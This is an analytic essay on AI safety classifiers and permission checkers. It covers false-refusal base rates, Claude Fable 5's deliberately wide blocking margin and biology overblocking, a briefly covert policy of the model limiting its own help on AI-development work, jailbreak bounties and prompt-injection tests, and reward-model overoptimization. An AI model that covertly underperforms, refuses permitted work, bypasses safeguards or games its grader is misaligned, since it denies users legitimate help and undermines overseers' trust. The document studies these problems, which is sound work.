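The evidence supports part of Drexler's claim about recourse. A little human advice can be effective when it supplies a limit that the predictor lacks, as the scope statements did. But Drexler expected the model to ask when it was uncertain, and the checkers in these studies often approved out-of-scope actions without registering any uncertainty. A system can rely less on the checker's uncertainty by asking about scope at the start of any task that could delete or change other people's things.

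## How often do they block what people would allow?

Permission checkers made far fewer false refusals once users stated the limits of a task. A guard on a chat model rarely has that kind of guidance. It has to find a few dangerous requests among a great many ordinary ones, with almost no information about the people sending them, so most of its blocks will be mistakes even if its false refusal rate is very low.

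Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and the guard catches 95. At a false refusal rate of 0.38 percent, it also blocks about 3,800 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only about 2 percent of its blocks are correct. At 0.05 percent it blocks about 500 harmless requests, and 16 percent of its blocks are correct. (Both rates are Anthropic's figures for its weapons classifiers, although neither is strictly a false refusal rate, as explained earlier.) In general,

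share of blocks that are correct = h × c / (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of those that the guard catches, and f is the false refusal rate. Catching more barely changes the result. A guard that caught all 100 harmful requests at the lower rate would still be right in only 17 percent of its blocks. The traffic matters much more. If 1,000 requests in the million were harmful and the guard caught 950, then 66 percent of its blocks would be correct, with no change to the guard itself.

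A guard can be worth having even if 98 percent of its blocks are wrong. Suppose its strict setting blocks 95 harmful requests and 3,800 harmless ones, or 40 harmless requests for each harmful one. That is a reasonable trade if the harmful request would have helped someone make a weapon. But a developer can't use that average to decide how strict the guard should be. If a looser setting blocks 93 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, the strict setting stops only two more harmful requests, with 1,650 additional false refusals for each. To choose between the settings, the developer needs to know how both kinds of error change from one to the other.

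### The margin around Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards deliberately set to block too much. It gave the same model with fewer safeguards, named Mythos 5, only to a small group of vetted partners. Fable's new classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). A fourth classifier covered the development of advanced AI.

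Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's cybersecurity classifiers block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a search for security flaws that could serve either attack or defense. They also block a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

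At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost everything in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and dangerous work often looks like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for instance, means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic expected many false refusals but thought misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

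Blocked requests usually still got an answer. In Anthropic's own apps, the answer came from the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice about the switch. Anthropic reported at launch that this fallback occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 percent above, because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of about 0.26 percent of a fallback, 5 percent of sessions would have at least one. The session figure also includes requests that Anthropic intended to block.

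Independent evaluators got much higher rates because their tests contain far more science than ordinary traffic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected their results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its main index. The figure was about 35 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

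Some evaluators also had trouble telling which model they were testing, because Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer's text. They had to search the logs to separate the two models' work. Users had a similar problem. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that many complained in July that Fable had become less intelligent, until an outside benchmark showed that the model was the same and a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

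### The restriction that users could not see

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first did not tell users when the model limited its help with work on advanced AI. Anthropic disclosed the policy in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, its main safety document. When Fable detected such a request, for example about building the infrastructure to train large models, it would still answer but would limit its own effectiveness. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03 percent of traffic, or 300 requests in a million.

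Researchers and policy experts objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologized and announced that such requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those in the other restricted areas.

In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, so the company could release it quickly with very few false positives. It has since called this the wrong trade-off and said that users should know which safeguards apply to them and why.

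The original argument for hiding blocks has some force, since a person who sees every block can keep rewording a request until one version passes. But when blocks are hidden, a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether a classifier intervened or the model did badly, so false refusals go unreported and nobody outside the company can check that they are rare. Drexler's plan for improving an approval model depends on complaints from users, who in this case couldn't tell when they had been wrongly blocked.

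The restriction also has a different rationale from the block on weapons requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says the company worries about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. The individual request may be harmless, and Anthropic does the same kind of work. Willison thought Anthropic should drop the category.

### The August rewrite and what followed

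Anthropic restored access to Fable on July 1, after a suspension over US export controls, and has since changed its guards several times. It reported more about the effect on harmless requests than about the effect on harmful ones:

| Change in 2026 | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| July: new cybersecurity classifier | More blocks in routine coding and debugging; no rate given | Blocks one reported bypass in over 99% of cases |
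| August: rewritten biology rules | Biology fallbacks down by about 85% | Still "generally" triggers; no rate given |
| September: Fable 5.1, with revised cybersecurity safeguards | Fewer false refusals than Fable 5 at launch, more than the less capable Opus 5 | Reaches the ceiling on a test of harmful examples |

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Fable could then interpret lab results, discuss symptoms and help students with biology, but it still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

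The 85 percent reduction covers all biology fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many of the newly permitted requests were harmless. For example, if there were 1,000 biology fallbacks under the old rules, 100 of them for requests that Anthropic wanted to stop, an 85 percent reduction would leave 150. If those 150 included all 100, false refusals would have fallen from 900 to 50 with no new misses. If they included only 80, the classifier would now let through 20 of the requests that Anthropic wanted to stop.

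Anthropic says that the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which have both peaceful and dangerous uses. The detailed rules make that plausible, but moving the boundary alone would also have reduced fallbacks. The classifier would then have missed more requests it should block. Anthropic's diagram of the intended result shows the boundary moving toward the dangerous end but stopping short of the dual-use requests. It does not measure how many of those requests now pass.

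Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports more on cybersecurity, including the share of harmful examples that the classifiers flag. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" this test, meaning that they score too high for it to detect further improvement. This is evidence against a large increase in misses on similar requests, but real attackers may send requests that differ from the examples.

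Anthropic chose a wider cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, yet expected fewer false refusals than at Fable 5's launch. The expected drop comes partly from better prediction and partly from a change in what Anthropic permits. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where such searches are more often an attacker's technique.

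Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported 85 percent fewer interventions on biology and medicine with the September release, and roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The biology figure probably restates the August improvement, since the system card says Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

The wide margin has continued past launch. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable 5.2, the public version, keeps strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic is expanding the programs through which vetted organizations can apply for Mythos 5.2. Restrictions have also spread to another model line. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to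 Fable 5's because it is more capable than Opus 5, which doesn't fall back to another model on biology questions.

### Who bears the errors

A low average fallback rate across all users can hide a guard that fails one group almost completely. If one session in 50 is about biology and the guard interrupts all of them, biology adds only 2 percentage points to the overall rate. Fable's launch figure of under 5 percent is therefore compatible with the near-total refusals that Vals AI found. Biologists would hardly ever get an answer from the model they had chosen, even though other users might never see a fallback.

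Users can also trigger a block without asking about a restricted subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. After a block switches the conversation to Opus, it stays there until the user switches back, so one false block can affect many later answers. When the user does switch back, the original request may set off the classifier again.

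Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any output appears, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It says these categories have the lowest false refusal rates. That keeps down the number of users wrongly charged, but each of them still pays for the blocked request and, if a weaker model answers instead, separately for that answer. Anthropic doesn't charge for blocks in other categories if they come before any output.

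Classifiers can also make more errors on some dialects than on others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues studied classifiers trained on widely used datasets of tweets that people had labeled for hate speech and offensive language. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Much of this bias came from the human labels. When the researchers told raters that a tweet was probably in African American English, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

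Those classifiers are several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current guards. The same problem could still arise wherever raters judge language they don't know well, because a model that accurately predicts their ratings will reproduce their misreadings. A low overall error rate wouldn't rule this out, just as Fable's didn't rule out near-total refusals in biology. Anthropic's accounts of the launch and the August update don't break down fallbacks by language or dialect.

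### Rates outside one company

The Bluesky study by Majumdar and colleagues allows a direct estimate for guards that other companies built, because F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (all flags + all violations)

Llama Guard 4 flagged 7.5 percent of posts, while 2.7 percent were unsafe. Its F1 of 0.24 implies that it correctly flagged about 12 out of 1,000 posts and wrongly flagged about 63. Its false refusal rate was therefore around 6.5 percent, and about five out of six flags were wrong. The same calculation for Shieldstral, which flagged 34 percent of posts, gives a false refusal rate of about 32 percent. These rates are far higher than Anthropic's, but the tasks differ. Most requests to a chat model have nothing to do with weapons, whereas a social network post can easily be rude, sexual or angry without breaking a rule.

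Over-refusal benchmarks instead collect harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and count how many a model refuses. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 80,000 such prompts in ten categories and a smaller set of toxic ones, without which a model could get a perfect score by answering everything. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too, which is the trade-off one would expect from moving a threshold.

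Refusal rates on these benchmarks don't measure how often ordinary requests are refused, because the prompts were chosen for being easy to misjudge. They may also describe the wrong component. The system card for Fable 5 reports very low over-refusal rates in its standard tests, which cover areas such as user wellbeing and bias. In the same month, evaluators found that Fable refused nearly every biology question. Both results can be correct, because a separate classifier may block questions that the model itself would answer.

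Appeals could provide evidence from real decisions. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users challenge moderation decisions. Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse their decisions. They must also report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation.

A reversal rate is the share of appeals that succeed, so it differs from a false refusal rate, which is the share of acceptable posts that a platform blocks. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, users appeal 100 of the removals, and the platform reverses 30. The reversal rate is 30 percent, but the known errors are 3 percent of removals. The other 900 removals may contain few mistakes if people mostly appeal when they are sure they are right, but could contain hundreds if most people don't bother to appeal. If the platform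 carried a million acceptable posts in that period, the 30 known errors amount to a false refusal rate of 0.003 percent. A platform could estimate the true rate better by having people review a random sample of all removals, including those nobody appealed.

### Fallback and the price of an error

On the GPQA Diamond science test, Vals AI found that Fable scored 93 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers had blocked, and 56 percent when each refusal counted as a failure. Opus must therefore have correctly answered at least 37 percent of the test's questions after the classifiers blocked them. Someone with this fallback on would hardly have noticed a loss of quality, but a developer who left it off, the default in Anthropic's API, would have received no answer to the blocked questions.

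The loss is larger when the stronger model has a real advantage. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and paddo cites a 5.1-point gap between them on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. According to paddo, the cybersecurity safeguards caused the gap on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A company that pays extra for the strongest model to do this kind of work still loses much of what it paid for when a fallback occurs. The founder of one company that routes requests among models told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

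When a false refusal does less harm, the guard should also block at a lower probability of harm. If the harm of a false refusal, F, is 1 and the harm of a miss, M, is 99, the earlier formula F / (F + M) puts the threshold for blocking at 1 percent. If fallback reduces F to 0.1, the threshold drops to about 0.1 percent, and the guard should block even requests that are 99.8 percent likely to be harmless. If this makes false refusals ten times as common, their total harm to users is the same as before.

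The formula also assumes that the weaker model can't do the harm. For cybersecurity, this is roughly Anthropic's case for the design. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, its classifiers fire so consistently on tests of hacking ability that the model performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8, which is already available to the public. The guard therefore removes only the danger that the new model adds.

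In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends the margin by arguing that Anthropic was never going to release Mythos to everyone, so the alternative was for users to get Opus all the time instead of 5 percent of the time. This is a good argument for users who would have stayed with Opus, but a weaker one for those who can choose another company's model. It also doesn't justify any particular false refusal, since a more precise guard would have been better for the same user. thezvi also wants Anthropic to reduce the fallback rate to 1 percent and then 0.1 percent.

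### Whether a wide margin still predicts approval

A guard may block a request that has a 99 percent chance of being harmless even if its predictions are accurate. Its score estimates the chance of harm, and the threshold for blocking depends on how much risk someone has decided to accept. If a developer lowers the threshold from 50 percent to 1 percent, the guard blocks more requests, but its scores don't change. A reviewer could still use the score to see that a blocked request was almost certainly harmless.

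But a developer can also build the margin into the rules that generate the training labels. If the rules forbid nearly all of biology, the classifier learns to recognize biology. A question about cell division and one about making a virus more dangerous may then both get very high scores, and no threshold will separate them. The classifier still predicts Anthropic's verdict under its launch policy, but it no longer estimates what Anthropic would think of the request itself.

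Anthropic hasn't said how much of Fable's original biology margin came from the threshold and how much from the rules. The repair suggests that the rules mattered a great deal, because Anthropic had to describe harmless uses and retrain the classifier, whereas changing a threshold takes only a moment. Whether a block counts as a false positive also depends on whose standard applies. If the classifier blocks a toxicologist who wants help with a legitimate drug project, the block is correct by Anthropic's standard, since the company intends to stop dual-use work, but the toxicologist, and perhaps most people who knew the facts, would consider it a false refusal.

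This complicates Drexler's claim that a limited model of approval gives useful defaults. Blocking nearly all biology was a useful default for Anthropic, which couldn't yet tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, and it let everyone else have the model sooner. But it was useful because of Anthropic's judgment about catastrophic risk, which the classifier was used to enforce. A reader of the newspapers and advice columns in Drexler's training data could easily predict that people approve of a student asking how cells divide.

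## How often are the predictors bypassed, and what follows?

The wide margin around Fable 5 was partly a defense against bypasses. Anthropic explains that someone who gets only slightly past the classifier's boundary reaches requests that are probably harmless. Most of the error rates given so far come from users who weren't trying to bypass anything. An average rate is much less useful for predicting whether someone trying to bypass a classifier or judge will succeed, because that person can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

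If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a predictor has a 0.1 percent chance of missing each attack, a single attempt almost always fails. But an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 5,000 has a chance of more than 99 percent. Halving the miss chance only means the attacker needs about twice as many attempts for the same chance of success.

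Real attempts aren't independent. In one of Anthropic's tests before the release of Fable 5, an automated attacker planted instructions in material that a coding agent would read. The agent ran on Mythos 5 with additional safeguards. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded in 0.41 percent of attempts. If attempts were independent, that rate would produce at least one success in about 22 scenarios. Only 11 scenarios had any, because the successes clustered where the system was weak.

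An attacker can also learn from failures, which raises *p* from one attempt to the next, and a bypass that has worked once will probably work again. The defender can lower *n* by suspending accounts that repeatedly set off the guard. Testers worry most about a universal bypass, a single method that works on most or all forbidden questions in a subject. Without one, the attacker has to find a new way past the guard for each step of a harmful project.

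### Paid attacks on the weapons classifiers

In an automated test of the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic sent 10,000 generated attack prompts to Claude. The classifiers reduced the attacks' success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. If each attempt independently had a 4.4 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts.

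Universal bypasses were much harder to find. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But they were attacking the early prototype, which was too strict to release.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a model protected by safety classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal bypass. Anthropic paid out $55,000. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real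 attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

For the 2026 redesign, Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk bypasses, meaning those that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions:

| Design | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses per million attempts |
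|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Cascade with a small language model first | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Cascade with a probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The last design has the lowest rate, but that rate is very uncertain because it is based on one bypass. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 28 per million, which includes the rate for the first design. If the two designs were equally strong, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the last design about 15 percent of the time.

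The one bypass of the last design took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and it wasn't universal. Nobody in the bounty program found a universal bypass of the cascade whose first stage is a language model, either, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. If nobody in a bounty program finds a bypass, this therefore shows that a bypass is hard to find, but one may still exist.

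Attackers may also get less capable answers from the model when they bypass the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested two bypasses on Claude Opus 4 using graduate-level science questions. The model's score fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one bypass and 49 percent with the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find bypasses that reduce the model's ability even less.

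### Government testers and other developers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI companies' safeguards by attacking them. As of December 2025, it had found universal bypasses in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, though the effort required had risen sharply for some systems. An expert using a publicly known weakness needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system's protections against biological misuse. Defeating those of a system released six months later took more than 7 hours and a new method.

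Progress was uneven across developers and subjects. Some recent systems could still be bypassed with basic methods that anyone could find, and protections outside biology were often much weaker. Capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, and AISI thinks the developer's investment in safeguards matters more. In a review of its year, AISI reported that its work on biological risks with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal bypasses.

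Anthropic expected Fable 5's cybersecurity guard to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Anthropic published these results at launch:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A few hours | A bypass for single questions about cyberattacks |
| AISI | About two more days | Sometimes several steps of an attack by an agent, but no reliable way to complete a long one |
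| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | No universal bypass; two that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Five days to adapt an earlier method | A bypass for exploiting a flaw in the Firefox browser |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | 5 percent of tasks completed, compared with 57 percent on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

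Participants in the bounties couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, which may be one reason it had more success. The public bounty and Trajectory Labs also tested Opus 4.8, with very similar safeguards, instead of Fable itself. AISI was still testing at launch and warned that its times shouldn't be compared with those for other models.

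An outside count by 0DIN, a company that runs its own bounty program, also points to improvement. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 previously known bypasses worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Another tester, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried 30 public bypasses on Fable and got no harmful answers to single requests about cyberattacks. Both results can be right if the testers used different bypasses or asked for different things. A count of bypasses also gives one that produces a minor policy violation the same weight as one that produces working malware.

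### Attacks on permission checkers

Attackers can also target permission checkers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, spent two weeks testing auto mode by adding synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. Anthropic doesn't say who paid for the work. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks it hadn't shared. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

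On the attacks Apollo had kept back, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 120 out of 1,000 attacks, the new one would stop about 60 of them and let through about 18 that the old one had stopped. Developers therefore need to repeat old attacks after a repair as well as try new ones. Anthropic doesn't give the rate of false refusals before and after the repair, so it is unknown whether the new version wrongly refuses ordinary users more often.

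Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review. The test had 72 scenarios with planted instructions, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could perform differently.

The comparison reflects differences between the models more than differences between the checkers. With permission checks turned off, attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time without a checker, so Auto-review prevented roughly 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Ten runs of one scenario also aren't ten independent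 tests. If only the scenarios count as independent, zero successes in 72 scenarios is still compatible with a success rate of about 4 percent on new ones.

### The suspension of Fable 5

A reported bypass led to Fable 5's suspension three days after its public launch on June 9, 2026. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards, but Anthropic said this wasn't a real bypass, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The US government then learned of a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

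On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

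Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass didn't justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company argued that applying that standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases of the most advanced models, because none can resist every bypass. Anthropic combines its classifiers with monitoring to catch what they miss. To support this monitoring, it keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days, including data from users who never attempt a bypass.

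Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government. It found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was testing a complaint about its own product, and its results can't be checked against the government's concern because the order had given no details of it. If the tests are right, the classifier missed something it was meant to block, but an attacker could have got the same help from less capable models.

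Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also wrongly refuses more routine coding requests. The 99 percent figure doesn't show how well the classifier will block other techniques. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. The response to one bypass had blocked every harmless request to the model for nearly three weeks.

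### A scale for severity

The dispute was largely about how serious the bypass was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a bypass on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Experts can work much faster |
| Breadth | The method works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
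| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The method works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the method takes months of specialist work | The method is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the score seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. A bypass with zero capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores. The Amazon report would apparently be level 0 if Anthropic's tests are right.

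Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find it then would have scored high, because the example assumes that no other tool could. The same bypass would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the vulnerability. This is a sensible way to measure what one bypass adds, but if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, bypasses of the better-guarded model become less severe on the scale even though attackers have gained more.

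### Bounties as a way of learning

Drexler's fourth claim was that adversarial challenges and pooled experience would improve a model of approval. Bounties add prizes to his "fool the AI" game, which gives people a reason to report errors they could otherwise exploit. A $20,000 bounty may not be enough to persuade someone planning a profitable attack to report the error instead.

Bypasses have become harder to develop, which supports the claim. AISI attributes part of the improvement it saw to companies finding and fixing universal bypasses faster. Anthropic's redesign also shows that bypasses can be reduced without increasing refusals. The final design had lower rates of both than the rebuilt 2025 design because it used better information instead of a stricter threshold.

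But Anthropic's bounties pay people for finding harmful requests that the classifier misses, not harmless ones that it wrongly blocks. These examples all train the classifier to block more, unless developers add harmless examples from elsewhere. The June repair made false refusals more common, and Anthropic later reduced them by other means. In Drexler's version of the game, a player could also have supplied a useful example by showing that the model wrongly expected disapproval.

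A bounty produces fewer examples of misses as the classifier gets stronger. The private bounty on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions and none succeeded, so it produced no new examples. To keep participants engaged, Anthropic decided to continue the bounty as work paid by the hour.

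## What happens when a model is trained to please the predictor?

Attackers look for a predictor's mistakes on purpose, but training a model on the predictor's scores can also expose them without anyone intending it. A guard or permission checker normally passes or blocks finished outputs without changing the model that produced them. When a model grader's scores serve as a training signal, however, the model changes to produce more of whatever scores well, even when the grader is wrong.

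The same flaw in a grader does much more damage when the grader is used as a target than when it is used as a gate. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a confident mistake that the grader scores above every correct answer. If the grader only blocks low-scoring answers, 0.1 percent of the model's answers are mistakes of this kind that get through. If a developer instead has the model write 100 answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer is a confident mistake about 9.5 percent of the time, because the mistake is kept whenever it appears among the 100. The grader is equally accurate in both cases. Training on the kept answers would raise the error rate further, because the model would write the confident mistake more often.

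### How a grader arrives at a score

A reward model usually learns from pairs. People read two responses to the same request and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give each response a score, r, that accounts for their choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

As before, σ converts a raw score into a probability. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. Training minimizes the penalty −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). The penalty is 0.31 when the preferred response is ahead by one point, and 1.31 when it is behind by one point.

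The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged. A reward model trained this way can therefore rank two responses without showing whether either is acceptable. A developer who wants to use one to accept or reject responses has to set the threshold using other evidence.

An AI judge is a general language model that scores responses against written criteria, called a rubric. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used such judges to assess proposals for AI safety research. The judge either reads two proposals and gives the probability that each is better, or reads one and scores it from 1 to 5. On the rubric's overall scale, 1 means comparable to typical language model output and 5 means comparable to a proposal from a full-time AI safety researcher. *TASTE* notes that rubric scores can also serve as a training signal, citing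 work by Gunjal and colleagues (2025) on tasks whose results software can't verify.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a developer can optimize a model for a grader's approval before quality suffers. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized a language model against the smaller ones, and used the gold model to measure the true quality of the result.

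One of their methods was best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the grader picks one. To measure how strongly this selects, they used the KL divergence, which says how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the model's ordinary answers. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of this divergence, true quality followed the curve

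R(d) = d(α − βd)

where zero is the average quality of the model's ordinary answers. The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the grader's errors eat into the gain. Taking α = 1 and β = 0.2 purely as an illustration gives these values:

| Answers to choose from | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
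| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), here 2.5, and falls back to zero at d = α/β, here 5. Most of the benefit comes from the first few answers. Reaching d = 5 would take roughly 200 billion answers to each question, so with these values best-of-n would waste a great deal of computing long before it did worse than no selection. Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model toward higher scores, can move the model much further because each step starts from the model the previous step produced. Its fitted curve is d(α − β log d), with different constants.

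Gao and colleagues settled on the formula for best-of-n using data for up to 1,000 answers. Its prediction held when they later ran the experiment with up to 60,000.

Random error in the grader explains only part of this. Suppose a grader's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero, and the variance of quality is four times that of the noise. An answer that scores 3 then has an expected quality of 3 × 4/5 = 2.4, and a higher score still means a better answer on average. Something else must make quality fall while the score rises. One likely cause is a feature that tracks quality in ordinary answers but not in extreme ones. For example, longer answers may well be more helpful up to a page, but no more helpful beyond that.

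Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model's errors more than a smaller one, which is mildly reassuring. But the gold model is a convenient principal because it applies one standard every time and the experiment treats its scores as correct. The curve therefore describes how a predictor's scores diverge from its principal's, but does not account for the possibility that the principal approves of the wrong things.

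### What later experiments found

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between pairs of responses, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length was probably not the only feature responsible.

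*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and graders of 0.6 to 4 billion, and asked how much the amount of data limits the result. Performance grew roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

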